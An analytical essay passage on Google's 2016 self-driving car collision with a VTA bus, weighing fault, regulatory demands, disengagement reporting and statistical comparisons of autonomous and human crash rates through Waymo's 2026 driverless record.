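The most telling evidence is footage from a forward-facing camera, which showed not much more than a car length between the bus and the GMC Yukon ahead of it, according to KQED. At 15 mph a bus covers 20 feet in less than a second, whereas a Lexus moving at 2 mph takes more than five seconds to travel its own length. Even if the Lexus had sped up as it pulled out, the bus would have had to brake sharply to let it in. It is hard to see why the software classed the gap as big enough, or why the test driver thought it was. Pritchard also called the move surprising, because Google had said its software was programmed to drive conservatively.

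VTA concluded from the footage that its driver was not responsible. Its spokeswoman, Stacey Hendler Ross, had already said that "you should not pull out in front of a bus". VTA had an interest in that conclusion, since it might have had to pay for damage to the Lexus, but the video and the timing both support it. A reader commenting on Templeton's post made the best argument against it, which is that California law makes an overtaking driver responsible for passing safely, and the bus was overtaking the Lexus. Templeton replied that two vehicles may share a lane only if both fit. The bus was going straight and the Lexus moved into its path, so the Lexus was probably mostly at fault, which is more than "some responsibility" suggests.

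News reports disagreed about which side of the bus the Lexus hit. A Bloomberg story carried by PropertyCasualty360 (2016) says the left, and Pritchard says the right. It must have been the right, because the Lexus was on the kerb side of the bus and was damaged at its left front corner. VTA's statement that the car struck the joint seems to conflict with the photographs of the radar in the door, but a long scratch runs along the side of the bus, so the Lexus could well have scraped past both as the bus moved forward.

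The summary in Mountain View Voice's *Google self-driving car blamed for crash with bus* (2016) describes the bus side-swiping the car. In the San Francisco Chronicle's story, which Consumer Watchdog reprinted as *Google Self-Driving Car In Fender-Bender With VTA Bus*, the bus "struck the SUV". Google's own form contradicts both accounts, describing the Lexus making contact with the side of the bus while moving into the centre of the lane.

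An independent claims adjuster was still deciding who was liable when VTA released the video. No decision appears to have become public. Pritchard had predicted that there might never be a legal ruling if the damage was slight and neither side pressed the matter. Korosec (2018) wrote that every American incident involving an autonomous vehicle had so far been settled out of court, except for one pending lawsuit over a different company's car. Google and VTA may therefore have settled privately, although she does not mention the bus in that passage.

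### Demands for an outside investigation

Mountain View police did not attend the crash, and nobody filed a police report, which the law did not require for a minor collision. Consumer Watchdog had petitioned the DMV in September 2015 to have the police investigate every crash of a self-driving car and to make the company release its video and technical data. The group repeated both demands on the day the crash became public. In Consumer Watchdog's *Google Robot Car Sideswipes Bus On Valentines Day*, Simpson called Google's one-paragraph account "not good enough to inform new rules of the road".

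The case for releasing data is stronger than the case for sending the police. Officers could have taken statements and measured where the vehicles stood, but the best evidence was in the recordings. California required Google to keep its data from just before and after a collision, and Robert Peterson, an insurance law expert at Santa Clara University, told Pritchard that there should be no dispute about what had happened because "it's all there". But Google did not have to publish the data. The public saw the crash only because the other vehicle belonged to an agency subject to public-records law. If the Lexus had hit a private car without a camera, outsiders would have known little beyond what Google wrote.

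On 3 March, Consumer Watchdog and several other consumer groups wrote to the US Department of Transportation and its road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Their requests, set out in Consumer Watchdog's *After Google Car Crashes Into Bus, Consumer Groups Call For Transparency*, included a public file of documents on self-driving cars and a public meeting before NHTSA issued a model policy for the states. The groups complained that neither body had yet held a public proceeding on the subject.

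A week later the head of NHTSA, Mark Rosekind, said the agency wanted a "more detailed exploration of what exactly happened". He had spoken to Google the day before and found the company "very forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Auto Safety Regulators Want to Know More About Google’s Car Crash* (2016). He also wanted to know how a regulator could make sure a company had corrected such a fault. NHTSA does not appear to have published any findings about the crash. In September 2016 it asked companies to submit a 15-point safety assessment voluntarily, and the transportation secretary said the agency would try to make this compulsory. Fortune (2016) connects the regulators' difficulties with a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016.

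California's DMV also reviewed the bus crash. It said determining fault was not its job, but it could suspend or revoke a testing permit if a company's conduct created an unreasonable risk to the public. It does not seem to have published a result either. Google evidently kept its permit, since Waymo reported 27,453 autonomous miles on California's public roads for March 2016, up from 19,870 in February.

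Simpson took the crash as more proof that the cars needed a human ready to take over. Experts drew much milder conclusions. Walker Smith said it had not changed how optimistic he was, since something like it was bound to happen eventually. Templeton welcomed it because Google was now working on how drivers negotiate with one another, which its cars would have to master. He argued that mistakes about who yields are very unlikely to injure anyone unless they involve something smaller than a car, such as a pedestrian. He may have underestimated the risk with buses, where standing passengers can fall if the driver has to brake hard.

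### A crash that was not a disengagement

The bus crash does not appear in the disengagement report for the period. Waymo listed seven disengagements for February 2016, all related to safe operation. It attributed four to unwanted manoeuvres, one to a perception error, one to a software fault and one to another road user's reckless behaviour. None involved a wrong prediction, the mistake Google blamed for the crash. The DMV's rule included accidents and collisions among the possible causes of a disengagement, but Waymo attributed none of its 124 disengagements that year to either.

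The collision did not meet the definition of a disengagement because the car did not detect a failure in its own technology and the test driver did not take over before the impact. If the driver had braked a second earlier, Google would probably have reported a safe-operation disengagement caused by an incorrect prediction, and its simulator might well have classed the event as a simulated contact. That year's report would then have listed seven disengagements due to incorrect predictions instead of six.

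A disengagement count therefore includes dangerous mistakes that a test driver catches but can leave out those the driver misses. The crash reports include missed mistakes only when they end in injury or damage. If the bus had braked in time, the same wrong prediction would have appeared in neither record.

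## Comparing the crash record with human drivers

The simplest way to judge Google's record is to compare its crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers. Pritchard did this for AP in June 2015. Google's cars had been in four accidents over about 100,000 miles, while the national rate was about 0.3 damage-only crashes per 100,000 miles. By those numbers, the cars crashed 13 times as often as human drivers. Google replied that Americans leave as many as 5 million minor accidents a year unreported, and that the recent cluster reflected how often fender benders really happen.

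Unreported crashes explain only part of the gap. *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) uses a federal estimate that about 60% of damage-only crashes go unreported. Adjusting for this would raise the human rate to 0.75 per 100,000 miles, still less than a fifth of Google's rate in AP's comparison. But AP also used a short period that happened to include a cluster of crashes. Over all the autonomous miles to early June 2015, Google's list of 12 crashes gives a rate of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on how one classifies the last-moment takeover. Both figures are close to the adjusted human rate.

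### Which crashes to count

A single crash total can include both minor and serious collisions, as three crashes from later in 2016 show. On 7 April a driver squeezing past a stationary Google Lexus on the right grazed it with a side mirror, which folded in slightly, but the Lexus had no damage. On 28 April one of Google's prototypes stopped at a junction, crept forward for a better view and stopped again to yield, and the driver behind ran into it at about 9 mph. Google reported both crashes to the DMV, as California required. On 23 September a van ran a red light and hit the side of a Google Lexus. *Google Self-Driving Car in Serious Crash in Mountain View* (Morris, 2016) quotes Google's statement that the light had been green "for at least six seconds" before its car entered the junction. Nobody reported an injury, but some observers called it the worst crash the cars had been in.

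In all three crashes, another driver hit Google's car, as was usual. Most statistics about human drivers would include the van crash but leave out the folded mirror. Robohub gives rough intervals for American drivers: a "ding" every 100,000 miles, an accident reported to an insurer every 250,000 and one reported to the police every 500,000. The human rate is therefore roughly two to ten crashes per million miles, depending on how minor a crash is counted.

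Schoettle and Sivak, of the University of Michigan, counted every Google crash and tried to account for unreported crashes by human drivers. They found 11 crashes in autonomous mode up to September 2015, all of them Google's, in 1.2 million miles, or 9.1 per million miles. Delphi and Audi contributed one long trip each, about 1% of the distance. The human rate was 1.9 in police-reported data for 2013, which they raised to 4.1 by multiplying damage-only crashes by 2.5 and injury crashes by 1.32. Google's cars therefore crashed about twice as often as human drivers.

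The study gave 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with the data: 4.5 to 16.3 for the self-driving cars and 3.5 to 4.7 for people. Because these overlap, Schoettle and Sivak could not rule out that the cars' true rate was lower than people's. Google stressed this concession in a statement printed by Michigan Public (2015). The concession was generous, because the intervals barely overlap, and if the cars' true rate had been 4.1, a count of 11 or more would have occurred only about one time in 75.

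The human figure has a bigger problem, which makes Google look worse by comparison. It divides crashes by the miles all vehicles drove, so a collision between two cars counts once even though both drivers crashed. Google's rate counts every crash involving one of its cars. About 68% of the human crashes involved another vehicle, so the average car was in roughly 6.9 crashes per million miles (4.1 × 1.68). At that rate, an average driver would have had about eight crashes in 1.2 million miles, compared with Google's 11, and chance could easily produce that gap.

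In January 2016 a Virginia Tech study using almost the same crashes found a lower crash rate for Google's cars than for human drivers. Google had commissioned the study, and a spokesman told NDTV that the company wanted "a robust methodology" for comparing its cars with ordinary ones. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues started from 8.7 crashes per million miles for Google and 1.9 for the country. They raised the human rate to 4.2 to allow for unreported crashes. They then graded Google's crashes by severity, using written reports, video and motion data, and dropped the mildest, which lowered its rate to 3.2.

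The severity levels came from an earlier project that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. According to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016), a Level 1 crash involves an airbag deployment, a tow, a violent change of speed or an injury that needs a doctor. A Level 2 crash causes at least $1,500 of damage or a hard jolt. Level 3 crashes do minimal damage, and the 3.2 figure excludes them.

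That rate rests on about four crashes. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* notes, from the Virginia Tech data, that the other seven were too minor to warrant an ordinary DMV report. Four crashes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles. If the graders had placed two of the seven in Level 2, Google's rate would have been about 4.7, above the human rate of 4.2. The adjustment may also favour Google, because the 4.2 probably includes unreported human crashes too slight for Level 2. On the other hand, the Virginia Tech study seems to count two-car crashes only once, as the Michigan study did, since it starts from the same 1.9.

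Virginia Tech's second comparison was fairer. It applied the same grades to the volunteers' 34 million recorded miles and found that Google's crash rate was lower at every level. Virginia Tech put most weight on the Level 3 result, saying there was "too much uncertainty" to be confident about the more serious crashes. Even the Level 3 result needs some care, because the volunteers' count included many kerb strikes identified on video. Google did not have to report kerb strikes that did no damage, so its count may be less complete.

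In 2017 Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, took a third approach. They read the descriptions of Google's crashes, kept those serious enough for a police report, and compared the rate with that of human drivers in Mountain View. Google's rate was 64% lower, but so few crashes remained that the difference was not statistically significant. They did not adjust for human crashes that should have been reported but weren't, which would have widened the difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) repeats the 64% figure.

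The choice of roads also helps explain why the results differ. Google's cars drove mostly on local streets in Mountain View, where junctions and queues produce many small collisions. The national rates in the Michigan and Virginia Tech studies include long stretches of freeway, so they are a hard standard for cars driven mostly in a city. But they also include driving in snow and ice, which Google's cars avoided. The IIHS study used Mountain View drivers, who are a better match for both roads and weather, so its design was probably the best of the three, although it included very few crashes.

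### Fault and the test driver

All three studies count crashes regardless of who caused them. Neither the Michigan study nor the Virginia Tech study found a car in autonomous mode at fault in any crash up to the end of 2015, shortly before the bus collision. The average driver is at fault in about half of their two-car collisions, so it seems unlikely that the autonomous cars avoided fault in 11 crashes in a row by luck alone.

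Even so, the cars may have surprised the drivers behind them. In eight of the 11 crashes in the Michigan study, another driver ran into the back of the Google car. Schoettle told Government Technology that people in Mountain View tried to get in front of the cars because they "might be overly cautious and stop". Goodall's *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* found that the automated vehicle was hit from behind in 73% of the crashes in California's reports, with no apparent change in the rate since 2015. The crash of 28 April 2016 fits this explanation, as the driver behind may have expected the car to keep going once it had started to creep forward.

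A more serious difficulty is that test drivers prevented some crashes. Robohub's *Automated vehicle crashes* (2015) pointed out that crash counts need information about when test drivers intervene. A test driver can do little about a car coming from behind, but can often stop the software from hitting something. The interventions therefore mainly prevented crashes that would have been Google's fault. The 13 simulated contacts in Google's first disengagement report amount to 31 per million miles, more than three times Michigan's crash rate. Some would have been trivial, and in 2015 alone the rate was about 13 or 14 per million miles. Even so, test drivers seem to have prevented more contacts that year than the total number of crashes expected from the studies' crash rates. Those rates are for the software with a trained human watching it, and may be far too low for the software alone.

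### How many miles would be enough

Deaths matter most, and Google's cars had caused none. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in 2016 how much a record without deaths can establish. Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a company has to drive far enough that a car with rate F would have had a probability of only 1 − C of getting through without a death:

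(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and the formula becomes n = −ln(1 − C) / F. American drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F, the death rate per mile, is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence (C = 0.95), −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

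Google's cars had driven 1.45 million autonomous miles by the end of February 2016. An average human driver would cover that distance without a death more than 98% of the time. At 95% confidence, one could conclude from Google's record only that the cars' death rate was below about 207 per 100 million miles, some 190 times the human rate. The cars had driven about half of one percent of the distance they would need to cover without a death to show, at the same confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human rate.

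The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths, and driving that far would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 fatal crashes. The calculation also assumes the car stays the same, but Google kept revising its software.

Crashes and injuries are more common than deaths, so assessing their rates takes far fewer miles. Paddock's report says a few million miles without a failure could be enough. Her statement to Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability" is therefore right for deaths but too strong for crashes in general. Google's cars had already had both crashes and injuries, so they would have needed more than a few million miles.

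A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that RAND ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. People have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on the road, and test miles add to that confidence. This reasoning is more realistic, but the contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, so "widespread deployment will be the true test".

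### Waymo's record without test drivers

Waymo has since driven about that far with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports a total of 271 million miles by September 2026. But RAND's threshold applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's main category for severe crashes combines deaths with serious injuries.

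By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's staff in 2025 found 79% fewer injury crashes over the first 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal (2026).

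IIHS published an independent check in July 2026. Teoh and colleagues went through the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and identified the crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than other cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

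The police question is subjective. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* also argued that the study needed far more data. That criticism is fair for Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly above the human rate but was based on only two crashes. For the four cities together, the 95% interval is 60% to 75% fewer crashes, so the sample was large enough to show that Waymo's rate was well below the human rate.

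How far the crash rate falls below that of human drivers is less certain, because it depends on the human benchmark used. The table gives injury crashes per million miles from IIHS and from an earlier Waymo release with data through December 2025.

| Area | Waymo's cars (IIHS) | Human drivers (IIHS) | Waymo's cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 1.98 |
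| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.77 | 7.47 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.65 | 3.34 |
| All four | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.71 | 3.90 |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is nearly six times that of IIHS. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, while IIHS uses police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's method better reflects the streets its cars use but relies more on the company's own modelling. Under either estimate, Waymo's cars have a much lower crash rate than human drivers.

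Both analyses make the cars look safer than they are in one respect. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", quoted in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), holds only for serious injuries. For all injuries, its own figures give a factor of between five and six.

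Researchers complain mainly about the data. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for its competitors. Waymo could also stop publishing if its figures got worse. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says current data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large-scale expansion.

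Teoh and colleagues call their 68% consistent with the 64% from 2017, and conclude that the company is maintaining a level of safety as its technology develops. But the two percentages measure different things. The 64% came from cars with a test driver ready to correct the software, while the 68% came from cars that drove without one from 2021 to 2024, mostly in other cities. The later results therefore don't show how close the 2016 software was to driving alone. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020.
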